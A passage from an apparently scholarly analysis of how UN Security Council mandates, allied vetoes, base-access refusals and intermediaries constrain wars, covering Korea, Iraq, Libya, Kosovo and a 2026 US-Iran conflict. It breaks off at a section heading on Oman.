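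Memoirs are weak evidence of the mandate's effect, because leaders like to present their restraint as respect for law. The directive is better evidence, since Bush signed it before the war and did not write it for publication. It confirms that his aims were limited from the start, but its conditions for removing Saddam suggest that he did not regard the UN text as an absolute barrier to doing so. Iraq met one of those conditions when it set fire to more than six hundred Kuwaiti oil wells, but Bush still ended the war without removing Saddam.

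Later events suggest that the regional balance and the fear of occupation restrained the administration more than UN law did. In February Bush had publicly urged Iraqis to overthrow Saddam. When Shia and Kurdish rebels tried in March, American forces did not even ground the helicopters that the regime was using against them. If the administration wanted Saddam gone and UN law was its main restraint, it could have quietly helped the rebels. But its officials feared that Iraq would break apart or that Iran would gain influence in the south.

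The mandate probably mattered more because it helped to assemble a coalition than because it was a legal barrier. The mandate made it easier for Arab governments to fight beside the United States against another Arab state, and those governments opposed a march on Baghdad. Egyptian and Syrian troops fought only in Kuwait. This is consistent with Thompson's view that a state accepts constraints when it seeks the Council's approval, although here the United States was constrained more by its partners than by the mandate's text.

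### Iraq in 2003: an old mandate for a new war

In April 1991 the Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire in resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles under inspection. Iraq accepted. The Council did not repeal resolution 678, and the United States and Britain later built a case for war on that omission:

1. In resolution 678 the Council had authorized force to restore peace and security in the area.
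2. Resolution 687 suspended that authority on condition that Iraq disarmed, but did not end it.
3. A serious violation of the ceasefire terms would therefore revive the authority.
4. In resolution 1441, which passed unanimously in November 2002, the Council found Iraq in "material breach" and gave it a final chance to comply.

Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, presented this argument to Parliament on March 17, 2003, three days before the invasion. Ten days earlier, he had advised confidentially that a new resolution was the safest legal course. He had also advised that regime change could not be the objective, but that removing Saddam might be lawful if necessary to disarm Iraq. The Greek delegate had used the same reasoning in 1950 for a different purpose.

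Opponents replied that only the Council could decide what should follow a breach. In resolution 1441, the Council had agreed to meet again if inspectors reported new violations, and the American ambassador, John Negroponte, had assured the other members that the text contained no "automaticity". The United States, Britain and Spain then sought a further resolution but gave up when they could not win enough votes.

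The opponents had the better legal argument, because on the American and British reading any member of the 1991 coalition could have restarted the war years later, against the wishes of most of the Council. That reading dated back to at least January 1993, when the United States, Britain and France bombed Iraqi air defenses and Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali said that resolution 678 gave them a mandate. Other governments tolerated the reading for that single raid, and in 2003 the United States and Britain used it to justify conquering Iraq.

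France could veto a new authorization but could not cancel the old one. The 1990 mandate was the same in both wars, so its wording can't explain why American forces stopped in 1991 but went on to Baghdad in 2003. By 2003, Washington had changed its view of the threat after the attacks of September 11, 2001, was more optimistic about an occupation, and had no Arab armies fighting alongside it.

Sanctions with no end date also proved hard for Iraq to end. In resolution 687 the Council had promised to lift its ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq disarmed, but this required the Council's agreement, which the United States could block with its veto. Within weeks Bush said he did not want to lift sanctions while Saddam was in power. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that disarmament alone should be enough. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed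 its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991. Iraq had not fully complied, because it had obstructed inspectors and hidden what it had done, but it had little reason to think that a full confession would bring relief.

### Libya: from protecting civilians to removing Qaddafi

#### The bargain of 2003

Muammar Qaddafi's government announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs, after nine months of secret talks with the United States and Britain. American aircraft began removing nuclear equipment the next month. Washington lifted most of its economic sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), the political scientists Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock attributed the success partly to the limited demand that Libya change its policies, not its ruler.

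No outside state guaranteed the bargain, and the United States could undo its concessions faster than Libya could undo its own. Libya would have needed years to rebuild a nuclear program, while the US president could restore sanctions with a signature. President Obama froze Libyan assets in February 2011, ten days after an uprising against Qaddafi began.

#### What the Council authorized

*The Politics of Peace Enforcement* (Whidden 2025) finds that the Council has authorized coercive measures in only eight cases of mass atrocity since 2005. In almost all cases, the violence must kill more than a thousand people, UN officials must describe it as atrocity crimes, and a regional organization must ask for or endorse intervention. The offending state must also have no ally among the permanent members and no nuclear weapons. Libya met every condition once the Arab League asked for a no-fly zone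 on March 12, 2011, as government forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi.

Five days later, in resolution 1973, the Council demanded a ceasefire and authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and civilian areas under threat of attack. The resolution ruled out "a foreign occupation force of any form". Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The Russian ambassador complained that the sponsors had not explained how they would enforce the resolution or what limits they would observe.

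Obama sent Qaddafi conflicting messages. On March 3 he said that Qaddafi must leave, but on March 18 he listed terms that a government could meet and still remain in power: stop advancing on Benghazi, pull back from three other cities, restore utilities and let in aid. The same air strikes could serve either demand, which is the entanglement that Pauly describes. Qaddafi could not know whether withdrawing his troops would end the bombing or only help the rebels reach him.

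The ban on an occupation force was also narrower than it seemed, because it did not exclude smaller groups of foreign soldiers. Britain, France and Italy sent military advisers to the rebels in April, and after the war Qatar acknowledged that hundreds of its troops had been in Libya.

#### How the campaign widened

French, British and American forces began attacking on March 19 and quickly halted the advance on Benghazi. NATO took command at the end of the month and flew about 9,700 strike sorties over seven months. In a newspaper article in April, Obama and the British and French leaders, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy, wrote that their mandate was not to remove Qaddafi by force, but that NATO must continue its operations as long as he was in power. The first statement gave Qaddafi no assurance, because under the second he could not end the bombing and stay in office.

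The rebels took Tripoli in August with the help of NATO air strikes. On October 20 they captured and killed Qaddafi after aircraft hit his convoy. The Council then voted unanimously to end the authorization on October 31.

NATO governments argued that they could not have protected civilians in any other way. Qaddafi's forces kept shelling the city of Misrata after his government announced ceasefires, and the commanders and headquarters directing the shelling were military targets. Qaddafi had also threatened to hunt down his opponents house by house, and any truce that left him in control would have exposed them to that threat.

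This defense is convincing for Misrata, where government forces attacked despite declared ceasefires, but less so for the campaign as a whole. In April Qaddafi accepted an African Union plan for a ceasefire and talks. The rebels rejected it because it let him stay in power, and the governments protecting them from the air did not use that leverage to make them test his offer. Later, NATO kept bombing government forces as the rebels besieged Sirte, where many civilians supported Qaddafi and the rebels were the main danger to them. A campaign that aimed only to protect civilians would have tried harder to restrain both sides.

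Two later accounts support that judgment. The British House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded in 2016 that a limited intervention had drifted into an opportunist policy of regime change. Robert Gates, the American defense secretary during the war, told the *New York Times* that he could not recall any specific decision to remove Qaddafi, but that officials had maintained a fiction about their limited goal. Some members of the coalition may have changed their aims, as the committee's account suggests, while others concealed theirs, as Gates's account suggests.

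#### Protests and lessons

Russia, China, India, Brazil and South Africa accused NATO of exceeding the Libya mandate, although South Africa had voted for it. The Arab League's secretary-general, Amr Moussa, complained on the second day that the bombing went beyond the no-fly zone his organization had requested. None of them could make the Council narrow the resolution, because the United States, Britain and France could each veto the change.

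The objectors could still refuse the next request. In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a mild resolution on Syria, and the Russian ambassador cited Libya as a reason. Libya may have been an excuse, since Syria was Russia's ally, and Whidden's conditions would have ruled out intervention in Syria in any case. Either way, refusing a later request does not help the target of the first war.

Other governments saw Libya as a warning against disarming. In March 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry described the 2003 bargain as a trick to disarm Libya before invading it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Qaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West. When the American national security adviser John Bolton proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korean officials reacted furiously.

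These statements do not prove what the governments believed. North Korea had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so the Libyan war gave it a new argument for a policy it already had. Whidden's finding that the Council never authorizes intervention in a state with nuclear weapons gives that argument some support. But Libya's program was far from producing a bomb in 2003, so keeping it might not have protected Qaddafi eight years later.

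The American and British governments could say that they had not broken a promise to Libya, because the 2003 bargain concerned weapons and terrorism, and they went to war over the repression of an uprising. The UN mandate made this position easier to defend, because the Security Council had never been a party to the bargain, and its authorization gave the two governments a respectable reason to attack the state they had persuaded to disarm.

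### Why a mandate is hard to end

A permanent member of the Security Council can veto a new mandate, and it can also veto a resolution to end an existing one. The legal scholar David Caron named this second use the "reverse veto" in 1993. Skeptical governments therefore have nearly all their leverage before a mandate is adopted. Russia could have insisted on an end date for the Libyan mandate in return for abstaining, but a week after the vote it had nothing to bargain with.

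The command that the Council asked the United States to lead in Korea still exists. *Legal Aspects of the UN Presence in Korea*, a 1972 State Department paper held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, identified two ways to end it. The Council could repeal its resolution, which the United States could veto, or the United States could report that it would no longer lead the command. The paper advised against ending the command without a wider settlement, partly because of a secret 1960 agreement with Japan. If UN forces in Korea were attacked, the agreement allowed American forces to fight from Japanese bases under the UN command without first consulting Tokyo. The mandate thus freed the United States from a limit that its ally would otherwise have imposed.

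The same paper shows that a lasting mandate can also protect the other side. Through the UN command, an American general controlled South Korea's forces and ensured that they kept the 1953 armistice. Without the command, according to the paper, South Korea would formally owe restraint only to the United States, and not to North Korea or China. The paper acknowledges that everyone knew the general's control was little more than a formality. But North Korea saw South Korea as a potential spoiler of the armistice, and ending the mandate would have removed one of the few formal restraints on the South.

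#### Time limits

An end date reverses the effect of the veto, because any permanent member can then block a renewal. The Council set such a date in June 1994, when it authorized a French-led force in Rwanda for two months. The French troops left on schedule in August, although France had its own reasons to leave.

The table shows what would have happened if each of the three Council mandates had expired ninety days after it first allowed force.

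| Mandate | Expiry date | Position on that date |
|---|---|---|
| Korea (resolution 83) | September 25, 1950 | UN forces had landed at Inchon but had not crossed the 38th parallel |
| Kuwait (resolution 678) | April 15, 1991 | Kuwait was free and Iraq had accepted the ceasefire terms |
| Libya (resolution 1973) | June 15, 2011 | Benghazi was safe and Qaddafi still held Tripoli |

With a time limit, the Kuwait mandate would have lapsed after its main purpose was complete, and nobody could have revived it in 2003. In Korea, the Soviet Union could have vetoed a renewal during the fighting for Seoul. A veto need not have ended the defense of South Korea, because other states could have continued it under the right of collective self-defense, but they would have lost the Council's broader authority to restore security in the area. The General Assembly would probably still have recommended unification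 in October, so the time limit might not have kept the war south of the 38th parallel.

A time limit on the mandate would have mattered most in Libya, where the intervening states could not have claimed self-defense once it expired. Russia could have demanded a ceasefire as a condition of renewal. But an end date also gives the target a reason to hold out. A seven-month campaign needs two renewals after the first ninety days. If each has a 60 percent chance of passing, the target has a 64 percent chance of outlasting the mandate, so it may refuse terms it would otherwise accept.

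A ninety-day limit also doesn't help against a fast war. In 2003, American forces reached the center of Baghdad about three weeks after the invasion began. For a strike on a few buildings, the Council would have to set a limit of a few days.

#### Reporting duties

The Council required reports in all three wars. The United States was to report on Korea "as appropriate", the coalition in the Gulf was to keep the Council regularly informed, and states acting in Libya had to notify the secretary-general immediately of the measures they took. In each case the states using force reported on their own actions, and their reports had no automatic consequences.

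Reports would be more useful if an independent panel wrote them and a renewal vote depended on them. The panel could compare the targets struck with the purpose of the mandate. Members might still disagree about whether the strikes served that purpose. Everyone knew by May 2011 that NATO was bombing command posts in Tripoli, and the dispute was over whether this protected civilians.

#### Responsibility while protecting

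In November 2011 Brazil proposed principles it called "responsibility while protecting", to accompany the "responsibility to protect", the commitment all UN members had made in 2005 to act against mass atrocities. Brazil proposed that states use force only after peaceful means had failed, that the Council limit the legal scope, operations and duration of each authorization, and that intervention never cause more harm than it prevents. Brazil also called for better procedures for monitoring how states interpreted the Council's resolutions.

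Western governments objected most to the first principle. They argued that if the Council had to try every peaceful measure in sequence, help might come only after a massacre. Brazil later explained that it did not mean a rigid timetable. Its term on the Council ended a few weeks after it made the proposal, and the initiative faded without changing the Council's rules.

The monitoring proposal addressed the right problem but would not have overcome the reverse veto. If monitors had found in June 2011 that NATO was exceeding its mandate, the Council would still have needed American, British and French consent to act. If the mandate had also had an end date, the same finding could have influenced whether Russia and China agreed to renew it.

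#### Ways around the veto

The General Assembly can act when a veto blocks the Security Council. In *Uniting for peace* (1950), it created a procedure for meeting within twenty-four hours and recommending collective measures, including force. A majority could use the same procedure to call on a state to stop its strikes. The state could lawfully ignore the recommendation, but partners that had joined because of the UN's approval would find it harder to stay.

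Caron proposed a more direct solution, in which the resolution that creates a measure also sets a different voting rule for ending it. For example, an authorization could lapse once any nine Council members declared its purpose complete, even if a permanent member disagreed. The permanent members would have to accept the clause in advance, and they have rarely been willing to give up control of a war they are about to fight.

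As with other limits on force, a striking state's response to a proposed end date is some evidence of its aims. Accepting the date doesn't prove that the state will stop then, since it may expect to ignore the date or find another legal argument for continuing. But if it says the operation will be brief and still insists on an open-ended mandate, the target has a reason to doubt the claim.

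## Allied vetoes and coalition limits: Kosovo in 1999 and base access in 2026

Once the Security Council has authorized a war, its members find it hard to withdraw that permission. But an ally whose help the striking state still needs can refuse at any point in the campaign. If the allies fight under a joint command, it can vote against a new phase or target. It can also close its airfields or airspace, or withhold troops or munitions that the striking state can't get elsewhere.

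NATO's members used their votes when the alliance bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999. During the war with Iran in 2026, several American allies closed or restricted their bases and airspace.

### Kosovo: a target list for nineteen governments

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, on March 24, 1999. Government forces were attacking the ethnic Albanian majority in Kosovo, a Serbian province, and NATO's *Kosovo Air Campaign (March-June 1999)* gives the purpose as halting a humanitarian catastrophe there. The alliance had no UN mandate to use force, because Russia and China opposed one. NATO's own governing council acts by consensus, so any of its nineteen members could block a decision.

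Planners had divided the campaign into three phases, targeting first air defenses, then military forces in and around Kosovo, and finally military and government targets throughout Yugoslavia. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Made It Work* describes an initial plan for a few days of strikes on about 50 preapproved targets, none of them in downtown Belgrade. The allies agreed to the second phase within days. They never formally approved the third, but they let NATO's secretary-general, Javier Solana, approve a wider range of targets. The campaign grew from 48 strike sorties a day in the first week to more than 600 sorties a day, according to the magazine's *Assumptions Fall in Kosovo* (1999).

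After that, a few large governments reviewed the sensitive targets, and France objected most often. It opposed strikes on Belgrade's bridges and on many sites in Montenegro, whose leaders were at odds with the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević. NATO had planned to bomb Serbian state television on April 12, but French objections reportedly delayed the attack until April 23. President Jacques Chirac later said that Belgrade owed its surviving bridges to France. *Allied unity*, a page on a personal website, cites a BBC report from that October in which NATO's air commander, General Michael Short, criticized the French vetoes.

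The United States planned its stealth aircraft missions and many of its cruise missile strikes outside the joint process, through a separate American chain of command. The French defense ministry complained afterwards that Washington had run part of the war outside NATO procedures. B-2 bombers flew from Missouri, so they didn't need European runways. On May 7 one of them bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the CIA had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency.

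Washington still respected many of the French objections, mainly to keep the alliance together. According to *While Milosh, Lady, lost his noble life*, on the history site Weapons and Warfare, planners treated cohesion as NATO's most vulnerable point and avoided strikes that might damage it.

The allies had more control over whether to launch a ground invasion. An army would have needed European troops as well as ports, roads and staging areas in neighboring countries, and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder of Germany publicly ruled out sending German troops. President Clinton had also said on the first night of the bombing that he did not intend to send troops to fight in Kosovo. Since both men were reluctant, the case can't show whether Germany could have stopped a president who wanted to invade.

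### The terms Belgrade refused and the terms it accepted

Before the war, Yugoslavia refused to sign a draft agreement from talks at Rambouillet, near Paris. The draft would have put a NATO-led force in Kosovo, and an appendix would have given NATO personnel "free and unrestricted passage and unimpeded access" throughout Yugoslavia. It would also have given them immunity from Yugoslav courts and free use of roads, ports and airports. A government that suspected NATO of wanting more than Kosovo could cite the access clause as evidence.

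The clause may have been less important than it looks. NATO had obtained similar transit rights after the Bosnian war in 1995, and the British foreign secretary, Robin Cook, later said that the Yugoslav negotiators had never raised the clause. Even so, the terms that ended the war no longer included it.

Two envoys carried those terms to Belgrade on June 2. Martti Ahtisaari, the president of Finland, which was not in NATO, represented the European Union. Viktor Chernomyrdin represented Russia, Yugoslavia's most important supporter. They had settled the text in Germany with the American deputy secretary of state, Strobe Talbott. By Ahtisaari's account, Milošević asked whether the terms could be improved, and Ahtisaari said they could not. Milošević and the Serbian parliament accepted the next day. On June 10, after a military agreement on the withdrawal, NATO suspended the bombing and the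 Security Council attached the terms to resolution 1244.

| Issue | Rambouillet draft | June terms and resolution 1244 |
|---|---|---|
| NATO access outside Kosovo | Throughout Yugoslavia | None |
| Foreign troops in Kosovo | A NATO-led force, which the Council was invited to endorse | A force under UN auspices with "substantial" NATO participation |
| Yugoslav forces in Kosovo | A small border force could stay | All had to leave; hundreds could return later for set tasks |
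| Kosovo's political future | An international meeting after three years, taking account of "the will of the people" | A political process with no date |
| End of the foreign presence | No fixed date | Twelve months at first, then until the Council decided otherwise |

Belgrade gave up more inside Kosovo than the draft had required, and less in the rest of the country. A promise to stop at Kosovo's border is easier to believe when the side making it has no right to send troops across. But the foreign troops were a short drive from the rest of Serbia, and neither envoy could have punished NATO for resuming the bombing.

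Chernomyrdin could show Milošević that Russia would not get him a better offer. This is compatible with Kydd's explanation that Serbia trusted Russia as a friend. It is also compatible with a simpler explanation, that Milošević could see the Russian envoy presenting NATO's main demands as Russia's own and did not have to trust anything Chernomyrdin said about NATO's intentions.

NATO kept its promise to stop bombing, and Milošević stayed in office until he lost an election in 2000. The Security Council reaffirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity in resolution 1244, but Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and the United States and most NATO members recognized it. Serbia could not use the twelve-month clause to remove the foreign troops, because their mandate continued automatically and the United States, Britain or France could veto any decision to end it.

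### Whether division reassured Belgrade

Belgrade had plenty of evidence that the allies disagreed. Italy's prime minister called for a pause in the bombing, and most Greeks opposed the war. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that when British prime minister Tony Blair said NATO wanted to oust Milošević, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright publicly corrected him. The Congressional Research Service's *Kosovo* also describes the war's political objectives as limited and its escalation as restrained.

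Milošević could have kept his office by giving way on Kosovo, so he might have settled early if these signs had simply reassured him. Instead he held out for 78 days, and his forces drove hundreds of thousands of Albanians out of the province. The RAND analyst Stephen Hosmer concluded in a 2001 study that Milošević at first expected the bombing to be brief and the alliance to split. Hosmer argued that he gave in largely because he feared much heavier bombing if he refused the June terms.

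By June the allies had united at a summit in Washington, attacked Serbia's power grid and begun to talk more seriously about a ground invasion, and Russia had joined them in presenting terms. The timing fits the idea that the allies' unity contributed, but so much else changed in those weeks that nobody can say how much.

A veto can make a target hold out even if the target fully believes the promise to stop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Belgrade would lose 30 by giving way. If it expects to lose 60 by defying an unrestrained air campaign, it should give way. If it expects French vetoes to limit its losses to 20, it should hold out. The vetoes support the promise of limited force but weaken the threat, which is Pauly's assurance dilemma in reverse.

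NATO's limited aims may still have helped end the war. Once Milošević expected to lose more by defying NATO than by complying, he could comply without handing over his government. So the same allied limits could have prolonged the war in April and made it easier to settle in June.

Belgrade also couldn't see exactly what the allies had forbidden. It could read about their arguments in the newspapers, but the target lists were secret, and a building that France protected one week might be on the list the next. (Belgrade may have had an early look at the plans. A French officer at NATO headquarters, Pierre-Henri Bunel, passed some of them to a Yugoslav agent in October 1998, and a French court later convicted him of treason.)

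### Who opened their bases in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Their stated aims, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026), were to bring about regime change and to hit Iran's nuclear and missile programs. A conditional ceasefire followed on April 8, but American strikes resumed in July. Because the attackers had announced wide aims, no ally could vouch that those aims were limited. An ally that refused base access could at most restrict what the attackers were able to do.

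#### Britain

Britain first refused access to its bases and then set conditions. Nine days before the war, as Lendon reported for CNN, British newspapers said that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had refused to let the United States use RAF Fairford in England or Diego Garcia, an island in the Indian Ocean, for a pre-emptive attack.

The refusal made the campaign harder to run but did not prevent it. The War Zone's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers' Role* puts Fairford about 2,500 miles from Iran's western border and the bomber base in Missouri about 6,500 miles away. If a bomber flew at 500 miles an hour and needed fourteen hours on the ground between missions, it could reach the border and return seven times a week from Fairford and about four times from Missouri.

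Britain's refusal applied to its own runways, so it did not restrict smaller aircraft that could move closer to Iran. *Operation Epic Fury and the US military presence in Europe* (2026), from the Warsaw research center OSW, estimates that the United States moved about 30 F-35s and 36 F-15Es from Britain to Israel and Jordan.

After Iran retaliated against countries across the region, Starmer partly reversed the decision. He said on March 1 that the United States could use British bases to destroy Iranian missiles "in their storage depots or the launchers" (*PM statement on Iran*, 2026). In a legal summary issued the same day, the UK government (2026) described the permitted targets as missile facilities involved in strikes on regional allies. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) notes that London had reportedly negotiated this limited concession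 with Washington.

On March 20 ministers confirmed that the agreement also covered missile sites and capabilities that Iran was using against ships in the Strait of Hormuz (Iran Watch, *Statement on the Conflict in the Middle East*, 2026). It did not extend to every base. In a parliamentary answer in April (*USA*, 2026), the defense minister Al Carns named only Fairford and Diego Garcia, and The Jerusalem Post reports that Britain left out Akrotiri, its air base in Cyprus.

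Britain would also refuse to let American aircraft attack Iranian bridges and power plants from British bases, the i Paper reported when President Trump threatened those targets, according to TRT World's *UK denies US use of British bases for attacks on Iran infrastructure*. Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer in July, approved use of the bases for the same two purposes when American strikes resumed, according to Al Arabiya's *New UK PM Burnham approves use of UK bases* (2026).

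Public evidence doesn't establish whether the bombers kept to these purposes. Drone Wars UK's *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026) counts eighteen American bombers arriving between March 6 and 13. They flew solely under American command and may have received their targets after takeoff, as some bombers from Fairford did in 2003. Almost none of them appeared on public flight trackers. The Ministry of Defence would not say whether it approved targets in advance or checked them afterwards. Drone Wars UK campaigns against the use of the base, but its account of what outsiders could observe doesn't depend on its view of the war.

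Britain could have asked for more, for example by making each week's access depend on receiving a list of the places Fairford's bombers had hit the week before. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in a letter to the attorney general that Britain was in a unique position to influence these strikes, because the United States had asked for the bases and presumably would have found the missions difficult without them.

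#### Spain, France and Italy

Spain's refusal was simpler and easier to check. Its foreign minister said that the United States could not use the jointly run bases at Rota and Morón to attack Iran. Reuters' *Spain refuses to let US use bases for Iran attacks* (2026) cites flight-tracking maps showing that fifteen American aircraft left the two bases after the war began. At least seven of them landed at Ramstein, an American base in Germany. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez later told parliament that Spain had rejected every flight plan connected with the war, including those for refueling aircraft (The Aviationist, 2026).

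The United States could work around Spain's refusal too. The bombing continued, although the closed airspace forced bombers to change their routes, according to an El País report cited in Daily Sabah's *Spain firms anti-war stance, closes airspace to US jets hitting Iran*. Trump threatened to cut off all trade with Spain and, in OPB's *Trump threatens to cut off trade with Spain* (2026), said that American forces could "just fly in and use" the bases anyway. An ally that expects severe retaliation may stop refusing, although Spain did not.

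France distinguished between supplying a war and attacking. It let American support aircraft use two air bases for logistics but closed its airspace to Israeli flights carrying American weapons, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In the skies*.

Italy refused to let American aircraft land at Sigonella, in Sicily, on their way to the Middle East. Schumann (2026), in a fact-check for Euronews, found that the reason was more procedural than political. A target that took Italy for another objector to the war would therefore have misread the refusal.

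These governments depended on the United States for munitions and controlled none that it needed. OSW estimates that the United States and Israel used more than 10,000 bombs, missiles and drones in the first week, and warns that European governments may wait years for American interceptors they have on order.

#### The Gulf states

The National (2026) reported that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia promised Iran's president in January that no one would use Saudi territory or airspace to attack Iran. The United Arab Emirates had made a similar promise days earlier. Iran nonetheless fired at several Gulf states that hosted American forces on the first day of the war, according to Middle East Eye.

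The evidence that American forces attacked from the Gulf is strongest for Kuwait. Gulf governments denied that anyone was using their territory for attacks, but France 24 located American rocket launchers firing from Kuwait on March 24 and 31 (*Videos show US missiles being launched from Kuwait into Iran*, 2026). A video from Bahrain also shows missiles heading toward Iran, though i24NEWS could not tell whether American or Bahraini forces had fired them (*Video shows ballistic missiles launched from Bahrain in direction of Iran*). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused the United States of attacking two islands from the Emirates. US Central Command had no response, according to Fortune (2026).

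Saudi Arabia gave American forces more access as the war went on. Middle East Eye reports that it opened King Fahd Air Base, in the west of the country, to them after Iranian attacks on American bases in the Gulf intensified. The January promise still held if the aircraft there only defended Saudi Arabia, but Tehran had no way to check whether that was all they did.

### What Tehran could learn from a partial limit

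An ally that limits which targets can be attacked from its bases may not reduce attacks on the excluded targets, even if everyone obeys the limit. Suppose the United States can fly 100 strike sorties a day from unrestricted bases, and plans to send 40 against missile sites and 60 against other targets. Britain then allows 20 more sorties a day from its bases, but only against missile sites. American commanders can use those 20 against missile sites and move 20 of the original 40 to other targets. Missile sites still receive 40 sorties a day, while other targets receive 80 instead of 60.

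| | Missile sites | Other targets |
|---|---|---|
| Without British bases | 40 | 60 |
| With 20 restricted British sorties | 40 | 80 |

In this example, the British condition would restrict the campaign only if British bases supplied more than 40 sorties a day. Drone Wars UK says more generally that British help frees other bases and equipment for offensive operations.

The permitted targets were also poor evidence of limited aims, since a state planning a longer war would bomb missile depots and launchers too. London had good reason to call the strikes defensive, because Iranian missiles were landing near British citizens, but the strikes also made it harder for Iran to resist any later attack.

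Britain's original refusal was, if anything, a bad sign about American aims, because a friendly government usually approves such requests. It also did little to protect Iran, since the United States had enough other bases in February to attack without Britain's help.

Iran's public position was that the purpose of the strikes made no difference. In a call with the British foreign secretary in March, Araghchi described American use of British bases as "participation in aggression", according to Dawn. In July, The Jerusalem Post reports, the Revolutionary Guards declared that any base from which American bombers attacked Iran was a legitimate target. Tehran would have reason to say this even if it valued the British limits, because it wanted to frighten the hosts into closing the bases completely.

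Iran's attacks are better evidence than its statements, and they don't show that it rewarded restraint. In a statement reproduced by Westminster Brief, the British government told Parliament that Iran fired two missiles toward Diego Garcia in March. Neither got close. A drone also hit Akrotiri, but the order of events is disputed. OSW writes that London opened its bases after the strike. In *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran* (2026), Starmer said that the drone had probably taken off before Britain announced the decision. If so, Iran attacked a British base while Britain was still publicly refusing to open its bases.

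Iran might have kept some bases closed for longer if it had not attacked its neighbors at once. Britain and Saudi Arabia both widened American access after Iranian attacks, so their earlier refusals depended partly on Iran's behavior. But to spare those countries, Iran would have had to leave alone American forces that were already in the Gulf and trust denials that later proved false in at least one country.

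### The refusal that stopped an operation

In May, during the ceasefire, Saudi Arabia brought an American operation to a halt, which none of the European governments had managed to do. Trump had announced Project Freedom, a naval and air mission to escort merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz. Saudi Arabia then refused to let American aircraft supporting the mission fly from Prince Sultan Air Base or through Saudi airspace, and a call between Trump and the crown prince did not resolve the dispute, according to an NBC report that Dawn summarizes. Kuwait also imposed restrictions. Trump paused the mission after about 36 hours.

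The escort mission relied on Saudi and Kuwaiti bases, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fakti, and the United States had no quick substitute for them. Escorting ships requires aircraft nearby for hours at a time, whereas a bomber can attack a fixed building from another continent. A host government can therefore veto one operation but have almost no power to block another in the same war.

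Tehran could learn little from even this refusal about whether the United States wanted a limited war. Trump publicly said he had paused the mission at the request of Pakistan and other countries, and unnamed officials disclosed the Saudi role. Nor was Riyadh trying to hold Washington back from a wider war. According to Nukta's *Saudi Arabia and Kuwait reverse curbs on bases that paused US mission*, Saudi officials said they had acted after American officials played down new Iranian attacks in the region, and that they feared Washington would not protect them. Gulf governments worried that Iran would conclude it could strike them without decisive retaliation.

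Because Iran learned of the Saudi refusal and the United States could not run the escort mission without Saudi bases, Iran could reasonably infer that the escorts would stop for as long as those bases stayed closed. Spain's refusal was at least as visible, but American aircraft flew around Spain. In Kosovo, Belgrade could see that the allies were divided and probably took this as a reason to hold out. A target can therefore learn something useful from an ally's veto if it can see the veto and the striking state has no substitute for what the ally withholds, but what it learns won't necessarily persuade it to show restraint. The information can also go out of date quickly. Within days of the pause, Trump and the crown prince spoke again, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait reopened their bases.

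## Intermediaries and guarantor states before 2026

Saudi Arabia could halt an American operation in May 2026 because the United States needed its airfields. Most intermediaries and guarantors control nothing the attacking state needs, but they can carry messages, hold money that neither side trusts the other to hold, or promise to act if one side breaks its word. Larger commitments have not always given better protection. An account in the name of Algeria's central bank worked in 1981, while several treaties signed by great powers failed.

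### Switzerland: a messenger that adds nothing

When two states break off diplomatic relations, each can ask a third state, called a protecting power, to look after its interests in the other's capital. The United States broke off relations with Iran in 1980, and Switzerland has represented American interests there ever since. In Swissinfo's *How ‘messenger’ Switzerland deals with the US and Iran*, Philippe Welti, a former Swiss ambassador to Iran, says a good channel must work at any hour, stay completely confidential and leave the message unchanged.

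An episode in 2003 shows why the last condition matters. The Swiss ambassador in Tehran, Tim Guldimann, sent Washington a proposal for a broad settlement with Iran. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, later said that American officials could not tell which parts came from the Iranians and which from the ambassador. The officials did not pursue the proposal.

On January 3, 2020, an American drone in Baghdad killed General Qassem Soleimani, who commanded the foreign operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Washington wanted Iran to treat the killing as a single act and hold back. Within hours, the White House sent an encrypted fax to the Swiss embassy in Tehran, warning Iran not to escalate. The Times of Israel's *Swiss back channel helped defuse US-Iran tensions after Soleimani strike*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says the Swiss ambassador delivered the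 message by hand to Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif. But the Swiss foreign ministry said the embassy's chargé d'affaires delivered it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Swiss deliver US message to Iran over Soleimani killing*.

Zarif replied angrily, but both governments described the messages exchanged over the next few days as calmer than their public statements. Meanwhile, President Trump threatened on Twitter to hit sites in Iran. On January 8 Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, after warning the Iraqi prime minister. Zarif announced that Iran had "concluded" its response. The missiles injured more than a hundred Americans but killed none, and Trump did not retaliate.

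Through the Swiss channel, each government could speak more calmly than it dared to in public and be sure that the messages it received came from the other. As Kydd's models imply, the channel could not show that either government meant what it wrote. Both governments also had other reasons to stop, and Zarif's announcement was public anyway.

Iran's armed forces were not reassured that night. Hours after the missile attack, the Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The Associated Press chronology in Gulf News' *US–Iran nuclear timeline* notes that Iran was expecting a counterattack and reportedly mistook the plane for an American cruise missile.

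### Oman: a host that could not answer for Israel

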